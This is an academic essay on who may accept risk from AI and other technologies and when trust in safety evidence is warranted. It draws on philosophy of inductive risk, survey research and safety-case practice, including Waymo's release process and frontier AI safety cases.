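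Disagreement about moral theory makes it harder to settle who may accept a risk on behalf of others. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) examines formulas for making decisions when people are unsure which moral theory is right, finds them inadequate, and recommends a more deliberative approach. Deliberation gives the people at risk a chance to speak, but somebody still has to decide if it ends without agreement.

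### Acceptable misalignment

Van Lier and colleagues apply similar ideas to robots that keep learning after people start using them. Designers cannot foresee everything such a robot will learn, so one proposal is to align it with human values and trust it to act well in new situations. The paper argues that full alignment is impossible.

One route would be to build robots that make moral choices themselves. This might require something like artificial consciousness, and robots that were free to choose could choose different values from ours. The other route is to teach robots a set of values, which runs into four problems:

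- Somebody has to choose the values, and not everyone can take part.
- A short list of values is too vague, while a long one contains conflicts.
- People's values change over time.
- Values come with exceptions and background assumptions that may be too complex to encode.

Van Lier and colleagues conclude that misalignment incidents will keep happening, and that developers should ask when the remaining risk is acceptable instead of simply maximising alignment.

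The argument for impossibility mixes two kinds of failure. The first three problems show that no robot could satisfy everyone's values forever, but no nurse or hospital could either. A care robot that serves a patient meat might offend his family without endangering anybody. Only the last problem is about a robot failing to learn what its makers tried to teach it, and the argument doesn't show how often that would cause harm. But the conclusion depends only on a weaker premise, that some risk will remain whatever developers do, and few safety engineers would dispute that. The conclusion also doesn't make alignment less important, because according to the paper, developers must still reduce the risk "as far as reasonably possible" before anyone accepts what is left.

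On this account, the remaining risk is acceptable under three conditions. The risk must be *limited*, meaning there are credible limits to the harm the system can do. This depends on the probability and severity of the harm, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, what resources the system has, and whether small harms could add up. A frequent failure may be tolerable if it is contained and easy to repair, but a low probability doesn't make a catastrophe acceptable. The risk must also be *justified*, which depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. The assessment must be *modifiable*, so that people can revise it when conditions change. For example, playground equipment that was once safe has burned children as summers have become hotter.

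The hospital's model could meet the first condition on average, because the tests support a low miss rate, but it fails the second if nearly all the misses affect one small group. It would meet the third if radiologists kept checking a sample of cleared scans and the board were willing to switch the model off.

A limit on harm is credible only if there is good evidence for it, and tests of a robot that keeps learning may not apply to what it learns later. Van Lier and colleagues address this problem by comparing such robots to animals. Nobody can predict exactly what a dog will do, but people know roughly what its body, training and surroundings allow, and they can keep it on a lead. Similarly, a robot whose motors can lift only two kilograms can't pick up a heavy object and drop it on someone, whatever it learns. An engineer can verify that kind of limit without predicting the robot's decisions.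 If developers can't establish credible limits, the paper recommends more testing, narrower uses, stronger safeguards or not using the robot at all.

The comparison is less helpful for software, because an AI agent with internet access has no motors to limit it, and its makers may not know everything it can reach. The paper leaves systems based on language models to future work, so its most persuasive answer to the evidence problem doesn't yet cover the AI systems that most people use.

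The other conditions need evidence too. Nobody can justify a risk to the people who bear it without knowing who they are, and a board that doesn't monitor a system gets no evidence that would lead it to revise its judgement. Revision comes too late for anyone already permanently harmed, so the first condition must cover irreversible effects.

The paper is less clear about who should accept the risk. It describes introducing robots as a staged social experiment. Developers first test the robot and make sure its appearance doesn't suggest abilities it lacks. A group of experts and stakeholders then decides where people may use it, if anywhere. Organisations such as museums or hospitals try it under supervision before people may have it at home. The group that judges the risk acceptable includes regulators, ethicists and people who know the setting, but the paper doesn't give those who will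 be exposed the power to refuse. It also sometimes describes acceptable incidents as of "minimal consequence to society", which could be true of an accident that ruins one person's life. The condition that a risk must be justified rules out accepting such an accident on that basis, but it would be stronger if the people at risk had a definite role in the decision.

### Trust and acceptance in surveys

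People who trust a regulator also tend to accept the technology it regulates. In 2005 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found evidence that this trust is more an expression of acceptance than a cause of it. Using three sets of survey data on British attitudes to genetically modified food, they tested whether trust leads people to believe the risks are under control and so accept the technology, or whether acceptance comes first. The second explanation fitted the data better. People seemed to have a general feeling about the food, good or bad, which shaped both their views of its risks and benefits and their trust in its regulators.

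If that is right, a regulator that does its job better may not win over people who dislike the technology, and high trust in a regulator may be weak evidence of how well it works. Surveys of this kind measure everything at about the same time, though, so they can show which explanation fits the answers better but not what causes what.

Other research treats trust as an influence on acceptance. *Public Attitudes toward the Final Disposal of Radioactively Contaminated Soil* describes work by Shirai and colleagues on soil from the Fukushima nuclear accident. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates the strength of assumed links between survey answers. Perceived risk lowered acceptance of disposal, social benefits raised it, and trust was also an important factor. These findings don't refute Poortinga and Pidgeon, because the researchers assumed the direction of the links.

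Scheer and Sonnberger explain the connection by saying that people who accept or reject a technology are really responding to the people and institutions behind it. Evidence on fair procedures fits this idea. *Important factors for public acceptance of the final disposal of contaminated soil* cites surveys in the United States and Japan in which people were more willing to accept nuclear facilities or waste disposal if they thought the decision process was fair. Offering them money did not always make them more willing.

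Many people evidently rely on AI systems that they don't trust, perhaps because the systems are useful or because their employers expect it. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans, and 55% of the AI experts surveyed, had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

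Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each get legal advice from an AI tool, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the benefits of each use outweigh its risks.

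The average rating was 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation, just on the favourable side of the midpoint. The ratings were almost identical even though EU law treats AI mediation as high-risk and AI advice to citizens as less risky. In their own words, participants named 17 kinds of risk from AI advice and 8 kinds of benefit. AI errors were the most common worry for both uses, and the lack of a human element came second for mediation.

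Before reading the story, participants rated whether AI recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased. Kieslich and colleagues averaged the three answers into a score. People who scored one point higher rated the balance of benefits and risks about 0.27 points higher for advice and 0.31 for mediation. A similar score for the German legal system, self-reported knowledge of AI and frequency of AI use made no significant difference. Together, all the factors explained only about 11% of the variation in ratings of that balance.

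The result fits the idea that people who trust AI accept more of its risks, but the score combines trust with fairness and lack of bias, so it can't isolate the effect of trust. The direction is uncertain here too, since enthusiasm for AI could raise both ratings. A person can also agree that the benefits outweigh the risks without accepting the risks. For example, she could believe that AI mediation does more good than harm overall and still refuse to let it settle her own dispute.

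Surveys measure only acceptance, but people's answers can contain arguments relevant to acceptability. One German participant feared that people less comfortable with technology would be at a disadvantage, a fairness concern that a developer's tests could easily overlook. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* argues that governments should look for ways to combine the strongest public intuitions with ethical theory, rather than ignoring them or simply following them.

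The percentages are a poor guide to what the hospital may do. A representative sample of 488 of its patients would include about 24 with curved spines. If all 24 objected to the model and everyone else approved, the hospital could truthfully report 95% support.

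## How far the two questions can be separated

In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance gave scientists the job of measuring risk and the public the job of judging whether it is acceptable. More than twenty years earlier, the philosopher Richard Rudner had argued that scientists can't do their job without making value judgements. If he was right, the statisticians who test the hospital's model are already helping to decide what risks its patients should bear.

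### Deciding that the evidence is strong enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

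Earlier critics of value-free science had pointed out that scientists choose their topics and have prejudices. Rudner thought these arguments weak, because choosing a topic comes before the science starts and a good scientist tries to suppress her prejudices. But nobody can do science without deciding when evidence is sufficient.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists run this risk long before they reach a conclusion. Her examples come from research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals:

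- **Method.** A stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but overlooks more real effects. False alarms lead to needless costs for industry, and overlooked effects lead to weak protection of public health. Using more animals would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.
- **Data.** Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the slides and settled the matter by majority vote.
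- **Interpretation.** The study had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a 1% rise in cancer, so it couldn't show whether low doses were harmless. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

The hospital's test could involve a similar hidden choice. Suppose the model also cleared ten scans with a faint shadow that only some radiologists would call urgent. If the vendor excludes these scans, the model missed 15 of 3,000 urgent scans, or 1 in 200. If the vendor counts them as urgent, the model missed 25 of 3,010, or about 1 in 120. A board that sees only the first figure wouldn't know that the vendor had excluded the disputed scans.

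In Douglas's view, values help scientists decide which errors to risk when the evidence leaves room for doubt. Values don't count as evidence themselves, so wanting dioxins to be harmless is no reason to believe that they are.

### Leaving the decision to somebody else

One reply is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether to act on it. Jeffrey (1956) illustrates this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* with a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will therefore mislead either the vet or the doctor, whereas both can use the probability.

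Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that real science doesn't appear to fit his view, since physics textbooks state their laws without attaching probabilities.

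MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, points out that a statistician can include her uncertainty about a probability in the probability itself. If she thinks 90% and 98% are equally likely to be right, she can report 94%. This seems to stop the regress in theory, but in practice she still has to decide when to stop checking her figure, and she would reasonably check it for longer if lives depended on it.

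Jeffrey's reply also doesn't help with the ten faint shadows, because somebody has to classify them before anyone can calculate a probability. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) proposes that scientists hedge their claims by reporting ranges, trying several models, or stating what follows from each assumption. The vendor could report a miss rate of 1 in 200 without the shadows and 1 in 120 with them. Betz's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose guidance sets out six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, with advice on how to word findings at each level.

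Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty could itself be wrong, and that deciding that the possible error is too small to matter is a moral judgement. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns, and that no practical decision would depend on the doubt that remained.

Hedging works well for one disputed choice, but ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 combinations, and somebody has to decide which ones the board sees. Hedging can also make a claim too weak to be useful. The vendor could be almost certain that the miss rate lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20, but the board couldn't decide from that whether to use the model. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, and defends freedom from values as an ideal to approach. Steele is less hopeful, and argues in *The scientist qua policy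 advisor makes value judgments* that advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate. An adviser who can report only "high", "medium" or "low" risk, for example, has to decide where a borderline case goes.

### What the evidence determines and what the stakes determine

Jeffrey relies on a standard rule of decision theory, to choose the action with the higher expected value. A skater who is 80% sure the ice will hold should try it if the benefit of skating is as large as the harm of getting soaked. The same rule determines how sure a hospital has to be before it deploys a system. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, *B* the gain from deploying a safe system, and *C* the loss from deploying an unsafe one, both measured relative to not deploying.

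1. The expected gain is *p* × *B* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*.
2. Deploying is better than not deploying if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.
3. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the hospital should deploy the system only if *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose the board counts the model as safe if it misses at most 1 urgent finding in 130. The vendor's test supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the model meets this standard.

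| Loss if the model is unsafe | Probability of safety required | Decision at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| *C* = 9*B* | 90% | Deploy |
| *C* = 99*B* | 99% | Do not deploy |

Both rows use the same evidence and differ only in the loss from a mistake. A larger test with the same miss rate, 100 of 20,000, would raise the probability above 99.9%. The model would then meet both requirements, but the requirements wouldn't change. The board could also reduce the loss without gathering more evidence. If a radiologist checked every cleared scan the next morning, the loss might fall from 99*B* to 9*B*, and a probability of 95% would then be enough.

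The formula gives a good answer only if the values put into it are good. The board has to compare missed patients with saved time on a single scale, and the result doesn't depend on who suffers the loss. The cut-off for "safe" is also artificial, because a model that misses 1 in 129 is hardly worse than one that misses 1 in 131. Jeffrey's full version of the rule doesn't need a cut-off, so the board could decide whether to deploy the model without declaring it safe. It would multiply the probability of each possible miss rate by the value of using a model with that rate, add the results, and deploy the model if the total is positive.

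When the possible loss is extreme, the required probability of safety becomes too high to establish. If a mistake would be a million times as bad as success would be good, the developer would need to be more than 99.9999% sure that the system is safe. Doubt about whether the safety argument is sound would almost always be greater than the remaining one in a million.

### Whether the stakes affect what people know

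Some philosophers think that the stakes affect whether a person knows something, as well as what she should decide. Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, imagine a traveller in Boston who hears from a stranger that the train stops in Foxboro. If she is going elsewhere on holiday and hardly cares about the stops, she seems to know that it stops there. If her career depends on reaching Foxboro, it seems that she doesn't know and should check, although her evidence is the same.

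Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical stakes affect what a person knows or is justified in believing. Stanley defends a version of this view about knowledge in *Knowledge and Practical Interests*. His best-known example is a woman who remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. She seems to know that it will be open this Saturday if little depends on it, but not if she urgently needs to pay in a cheque.

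Fantl and McGrath don't rely only on such intuitions. They argue that if the traveller knows the train stops in Foxboro, and knows that boarding is best if it does, then she knows that boarding is best, so boarding is rational. But when her career is at stake, boarding without checking isn't rational, so she must not know that the train stops there. Gao, in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*, describes a later version of the argument as a choice between three claims that can't all be true:

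- Whether someone knows something depends only on factors related to truth, such as evidence.
- People can know something despite a small chance of being wrong.
- If someone knows something, she may rely on it when she acts.

If the stakes are high enough, a small chance of error makes it wrong to act. Fantl and McGrath therefore reject the first claim.

Their opponents say that the stakes affect only what the traveller should do. Fantl and McGrath discuss a reply from Richard Foley, who separates rational belief, which aims only at accuracy, from responsible belief, which takes account of a person's other goals. The traveller may be equally rational in both cases but irresponsible if she doesn't check when her career is at stake. Weatherson (2005) argues in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* that the same evidence justifies the same degree of confidence in both cases, but that the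 stakes help determine whether that confidence amounts to believing something outright.

Weatherson later accepted that practical interests affect knowledge, but he thinks the odds matter, not the size of the stakes. In his *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism*, a man is at most 95% sure where a shop is and could check his phone. Not checking saves him a few seconds, but if he is wrong he has to walk around the block, which is about 20 times as bad. By the formula above, he would need to be 20/21 sure, or about 95.2%, to skip checking, so he should check. Very little is at stake, yet Weatherson concludes that the man doesn't know where the shop is. Weatherson (2024) still holds that a person loses knowledge when the odds are long. The formula also depends on the odds rather than the size of the stakes, because multiplying both *B* and *C* by 1,000 doesn't change the required probability.

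For the hospital, the dispute is about what "warranted" means. Suppose a doctor who has read the vendor's report believes that the model is safe. If pragmatic encroachment is true, her belief could be warranted when the harm from a mistake is 9*B* and unwarranted when it is 99*B*. If pragmatic encroachment is false, 95% confidence is warranted in both cases, but she shouldn't rely on the model at 99*B*. Both sides can agree that she shouldn't use it at 99*B*, and most could agree that the evidence supports 95% confidence. A few philosophers think that even rational degrees of confidence depend on the stakes. One problem with this view, which Gao notes, is that someone whose confidence shifted with the stakes could accept a series of bets certain to lose money.

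According to Stanley's version of pragmatic encroachment, whether someone knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for the believer. A vendor with little to lose might therefore know that the model is safe, while a patient whose life is at stake doesn't, even though she has the same report. Her doctor would then learn little from the vendor's assurance that it "knows" the model is safe. Counting harm to other people among the vendor's stakes would help, but the vendor can avoid the problem entirely by stating the probability and the limit on the miss rate.

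### Assessing risks and managing them

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, recommended that regulators clearly distinguish risk assessment from risk management. Assessors would identify a hazard, work out how the harm depends on the dose, estimate people's exposure and describe the resulting risk. Managers would then decide what to do about it, taking costs and politics into account. The council didn't want a separate agency for each job. It also acknowledged that assessors often have to choose between assumptions on questions science can't settle, such as whether a chemical has a safe dose, and it recommended written guidelines for those choices.

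The council revised this approach in its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*. An assessment can be scientifically excellent and still answer a question that none of the affected people were asking. The council therefore recommended that officials and affected people help frame the problem from the start, with analysis and discussion informing each other throughout. At the hospital, patients with curved spines might have asked for separate results for their group, while a statistician who had never spoken to them might have reported only the total.

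MacGillivray defends a version of the original distinction. He accepts that values determine which risks to study and what to do about them, but wants the analysis of evidence to aim only at accuracy. One reason is that the harm from an error depends on the decision. Overestimating flood risk has different consequences if the government resettles a town than if it improves an evacuation plan, and an assessor may not know which it will do. Other people may also reuse the estimate for purposes the assessor never considered.

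MacGillivray adds that assessors often have less freedom than Douglas supposes, because regulators' rules specify which model or significance level to use. Somebody still has to write those rules, and he concedes that this moves the problem from individual scientists to institutions, but he thinks institutions are better placed to deal with it. They have more time and authority, and other people can read and criticise a written rule.

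### Three positions

These arguments support three different views of the relation between the two questions:

| Position | What it holds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full separation | Assessors can do their whole job without value judgements | Somebody has to classify the ten faint shadows |
| Separate questions with a shared threshold | Evidence determines the probability and values determine how high it must be, but assessors need to know the requirement | Assessors can't disclose every choice they make |
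| No separation | The stakes help determine how strong the evidence is | The same 15 misses in 3,000 scans seem equally informative whatever a miss costs |

Rudner's argument shows that nobody can accept a safety claim as a basis for action without deciding how much certainty is enough. It doesn't show that the person who calculates the probability has to make that decision, and Jeffrey's reply succeeds on this point. Douglas's argument is a stronger objection to fully separating the two questions, because assessors make choices that affect the probability itself. Assessors can reveal the most important of these choices by hedging, but not all of them.

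This does not show that the questions are inseparable. Fantl and McGrath hold that even if pragmatic encroachment is true, the traveller has the same evidence in both cases, and that having a lot at stake is not evidence for or against anything. Gao reports that Juan Comesaña goes further and argues that higher stakes can leave a person with less evidence. For the hospital, this would mean that a test of 3,000 scans becomes weaker evidence when a miss becomes more harmful, which is hard to believe when neither the model nor the scans have changed.

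The intermediate position therefore fits the arguments best. It also explains why assessors and decision-makers need to talk before a test begins. A statistician can't tell how many scans to collect until she knows how much confidence the board requires. She can still report the results without making them look better or worse because of what the board might do with them.

### Counting caution twice

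If both assessors and decision-makers add a margin for safety, the hospital may end up more cautious than anyone intended. Suppose the evidence supports a 95% probability that the model is safe, and the board requires 90% because it considers approving an unsafe model nine times as bad as approving a safe one is good. The hospital's statistician also worries about patients, so she triples the 5% doubt and reports a probability of 85%. The board then rejects the model, even though the evidence meets its 90% requirement.

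The statistician triples the doubt and the board permits at most 10%, so the model can pass only if the real doubt is below 3.3%. This raises the real requirement to 96.7% confidence, which would be right if a mistake were 29 times as bad as success is good. The board never made that judgement, and the statistician may not have realised that she was making it for them.

Such caution can harm patients. If the hospital's radiologists miss 1 urgent finding in 100 and the model misses 1 in 200, rejecting the model means missing urgent findings in about five more patients a year. The adjusted figure could also mislead anyone who used it for another purpose, such as the lecturer who wants old scans for a teaching folder.

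MacGillivray proposes accounting for values openly in the decision and keeping them out of the risk estimate. The statistician would report 95%, along with her doubts about the test, and the board could raise its requirement if it wanted more protection. She may still lower the probability if she finds a reason to doubt the evidence, such as mislabelled scans. But if she lowers it because missing a patient would be a tragedy, she is counting a harm the board has already included in *C*. An AI company can make the same mistake by raising a model's risk rating because the evidence is uncertain and then comparing the rating with a limit it has already tightened for the same reason.

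## Safety cases and the confidence placed in them

If a statistician triples her doubt about a model without telling anyone, the board can't correct for it. This is harder to do in a safety case, because its writers have to state what counts as safe, what evidence they have and how it supports the claim.

Companies in industries such as energy and transport used to show that a product was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules didn't make companies examine the safety of the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes safety cases as the alternative that emerged. The developer has to show that the risk is low enough, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

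### The parts of a safety case

Suppose the first hospital has a radiologist read the scans of patients with severely curved spines and lets the model clear the rest. A short safety case for this arrangement might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The arrangement is acceptably safe for reading chest scans at this hospital. |
| Context | The case covers the current version of the model and the hospital's present scanners. "Acceptably safe" means that no group of patients faces a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 of dying from a missed finding. |
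| Argument | Every patient either has a severely curved spine or does not, so it is enough to show that the risk is within the limit for both groups. |
| First sub-claim | For patients without curved spines, the yearly risk is at most 1 in 475,000. |
| Evidence | The model missed none of 2,850 urgent scans from such patients in the vendor's test. |
| Second sub-claim | For patients with curved spines, the yearly risk is about 1 in 50,000. |
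| Evidence | An audit found that the hospital's radiologists miss 1 urgent finding in 100. |

The first figure comes from the rule of three. With no misses in 2,850 scans, the miss rate is at most about 1 in 950 at 95% confidence, so the yearly risk is at most

1/50 × 1/950 × 1/10 = 1/475,000.

The radiologists' miss rate of 1 in 100 gives 1 in 50,000 in the same way.

The argument also depends on assumptions that the table leaves out: that the hospital recognises curved spines before the model clears the scans, that one scanned patient in 50 has an urgent finding, and that one miss in 10 is fatal. A full case would include these as side-claims, with evidence for each, so that reviewers could challenge them. Engineers often draw the whole argument as a tree that runs from the top claim down to the evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military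 aircraft had a safety case in one such format, Goal Structuring Notation.

The phrase "acceptably safe" combines two judgements that people confuse, but the safety case separates them. The context sets the acceptance criterion by defining "acceptably safe", while the argument and evidence give the grounds for believing that the arrangement meets it. If the board tightened the limit to 1 in a million, the case would fail even though nobody had learned anything new about the model. If somebody discovered that the vendor had mislabelled its test scans, the board would lose its reason to believe the first sub-claim, but the limit would stay the same.

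Nothing in the case supports the limit itself. A reader could accept every step and still think that 1 in 10,000 is too high for a hospital. According to Buhl and colleagues, regulators usually set such objectives, and if the developer chooses them, reviewers should assess that choice too. A board that also required the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable would need a third sub-claim, that no further precaution was worth taking. The vendor's test alone couldn't support that sub-claim.

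### A separate argument for confidence

Safety engineers have often put reasons for safety and reasons for confidence into the same argument. In the hospital example, an argument might include the statements that a radiologist reads the difficult scans and that three doctors checked the labels on the test scans. These statements support different conclusions. The radiologist reduces the danger to patients with curved spines, whereas the label check leaves the danger unchanged but gives the board more reason to believe the vendor's result.

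Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed writing two arguments. The safety argument covers what makes the system safe, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust the safety argument's structure and evidence. They hold that separating the two makes the purpose of each clearer and helps writers leave out superfluous evidence. The separation also stops a hospital from mistaking one argument for the other, since documenting the quality of a test does not make a model miss fewer scans. *Risk Management Core* (2023) adopts a similar division for driverless cars and holds that a decision to approve a car is justifiable only with both arguments.

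The two questions are connected again when somebody has to decide whether the confidence argument is strong enough, because, as Rudner pointed out, that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They are also connected in the part of the safety case that states its context. A careful reviewer might ask why she should be confident that 1 in 10,000 is the right limit, and no evidence about the model could answer that question.

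### Doubts that remain

Assurance 2.0, a method from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets a demanding standard for believing the top claim. The developer should have considered objections so thoroughly that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe its three stages:

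1. The writers build a positive case, in which every step follows logically and strong evidence supports the lowest claims.
2. They look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, the quality of the evidence or the step from one to the other. Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it.
3. They record the doubts they couldn't remove, and somebody judges whether these are within acceptable bounds.

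In the first stage, evidence is strong only if it changes what people believe. A test report that leaves the board 95% sure of a claim has contributed very little if the board was already 94% sure because of the vendor's reputation, but a lot if the board started at 50%. A second piece of evidence adds most when it differs in kind from the first, so an audit of real patients would usually help more than another test on similar archived scans.

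For the second stage, suppose a reviewer raises three doubts about the hospital's case.

She first objects that somebody noticed the pattern of misses only after seeing the results. Anyone can pick out a group that contains all of a model's misses and then report that the model missed none of the others. This is a good objection, so the vendor runs a new test on 900 urgent scans from patients without curved spines, and the model misses none. The upper limits are now 1 in 300 for the miss rate and 1 in 150,000 for the yearly risk. The new risk limit is higher than the earlier figure of 1 in 475,000, but the board has better reason to believe it.

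She then doubts that staff will recognise every curved spine. If they overlook 1 in 50, the model will clear the scans of 50 such patients a year, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, so the hospital should expect about one extra death every 100 years. The hospital can't rule this out, so it records a residual doubt and asks the board to accept that doubt.

Her last doubt concerns patients who arrive struggling to breathe, one in four of whom has an urgent finding. Those without curved spines face a risk of at most 1 in 12,000, which is within the limit. But those with curved spines face

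1/4 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/4,000,

which is over it, even though a radiologist reads their scans. The board could pay for a second radiologist for these patients, or it could change the criterion so that no group may be worse off than it was before the model arrived. More evidence wouldn't tell the board which to do.

For most of the process, Assurance 2.0 separates the question of whether trust is warranted from the question of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the writers of a safety case first try to answer each doubt with evidence or by changing the system. The third stage brings the questions together by treating a gap in knowledge as a risk that somebody has to accept. Barrett and colleagues note that the method requires this risk to be assessed but doesn't appear to specify how. The hospital could calculate the risk of overlooked spines because it had a plausible rate and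 knew how much harm a miss would cause. Such figures are seldom available for doubts about more advanced systems.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) makes "absence of unreasonable risk" the top goal of Waymo's safety case for its driverless cars. Car industry standards define an unreasonable risk as one that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can't measure that directly, so Waymo divides the goal into acceptance criteria with measurable targets. These cover hazards from the car's design, such as a blind spot between sensors, from its driving, such as passing too close to a cyclist, and from the running of the service, such as improperly secured cargo.

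Waymo assesses the credibility of the case separately, by asking about three things:

- **The argument.** Is each acceptance criterion reasonable, and do the criteria together support the top goal?
- **The evidence.** Did the engineers produce it rigorously, and does it cover enough of the situations that matter?
- **The implementation.** Do people at the company follow the processes that the case describes, and do they update it?

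The second and third checks concern whether to believe the case. The first also concerns whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it covers whether the targets are justified, which depends partly on how much risk other road users should have to bear. Somebody who calls the whole case "credible" has therefore also made a judgement about acceptability, perhaps without noticing.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo uses before it approves new software. Some concern how the car performs. For example, Waymo compares the car's predicted collision rate with a benchmark from human drivers, and its ability to avoid collisions with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. Other criteria cover traffic rules, cybersecurity, cars that stop where they shouldn't, and encounters with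 pedestrians and cyclists. Several concern processes, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses.

No formula combines the twelve results. Waymo considers a full numerical total of the risk unachievable at present, so senior staff weigh the results together. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases in the past. Responsibility rises through three levels:

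1. The owner of each method reports the results and recommends targets.
2. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. A Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it.

Besides passing or failing the software, the Safety Board can restrict the weather and roads in which it may drive, introduce it gradually, limit its total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. A mileage limit bounds the harm if the evidence turns out to be wrong. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet limited to 10 million miles would cause about 0.1 deaths on average. If the software were three times as deadly as human drivers, the figure would still be only about 0.3. The company can therefore accept weaker evidence for a small release than for a large one, and use the small release to gather more evidence.

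At Waymo, safety experts write the safety case and a separate Safety Board decides on each release. The experts neither developed nor ran the evaluation methods. The owners of those methods check that the case describes them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. The experts document the release process and test whether applying it consistently would keep the risk reasonable. This arrangement separates the question of whether trust is warranted from the question of whether the remaining risk is acceptable better than a single committee would. Setting the targets in advance also makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

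Waymo (2025) calls the paper by Favarò and colleagues the most detailed public account that any driverless-car company has given of its safety processes. The paper explains who accepts the risk and in what order, but not how much risk they accept. Outsiders can't check whether the targets are strict enough because the paper leaves the numbers out. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing which measurements to use.

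*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that UN and EU rules also define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The rules are less clear about how developers should handle what net accident statistics leave out, such as who has the accidents. Software that halved total collisions but hit more cyclists might pass a comparison of totals, which is one reason for Waymo to have a separate criterion for vulnerable road users.

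### Safety cases for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a general-purpose model that anyone with an online account can use. They define an unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event. The evidence includes tests of dangerous abilities, expert advice on which abilities matter, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and the developer has to write a new case if the model improves by more than that.

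The evidence in this sketch is far too weak for its criterion. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in the argument and think the yearly probability of such an event would be 1 in 10,000 if the argument were wrong. Their 5% doubt alone then contributes a yearly probability of 5 in a million, 50 times the limit. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that the sketch would be good enough in practice, and they expect early cases to use a vaguer objective, such as "the system does not pose unacceptable risk". That would avoid the mismatch but set no specific limit, so two reviewers could approve the same case with very different limits in mind.

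A developer can also argue that its safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause harm, or that other trustworthy AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these arguments lacked well-established methods, and that developers would need them once models became capable enough to be dangerous. Since then, it has become harder to argue that a model is unable to cause harm, because models have improved so much.

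Barrett and colleagues examine a safety case whose top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim is either true or false, but nobody can assert it unconditionally, because the evidence comes from measurements and forecasts that could be wrong. They compare the claim to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts have been wrong 1 time in 20, listeners should have 95% confidence in the prediction. That confidence describes how reliable the forecasting is and isn't part of the forecast.

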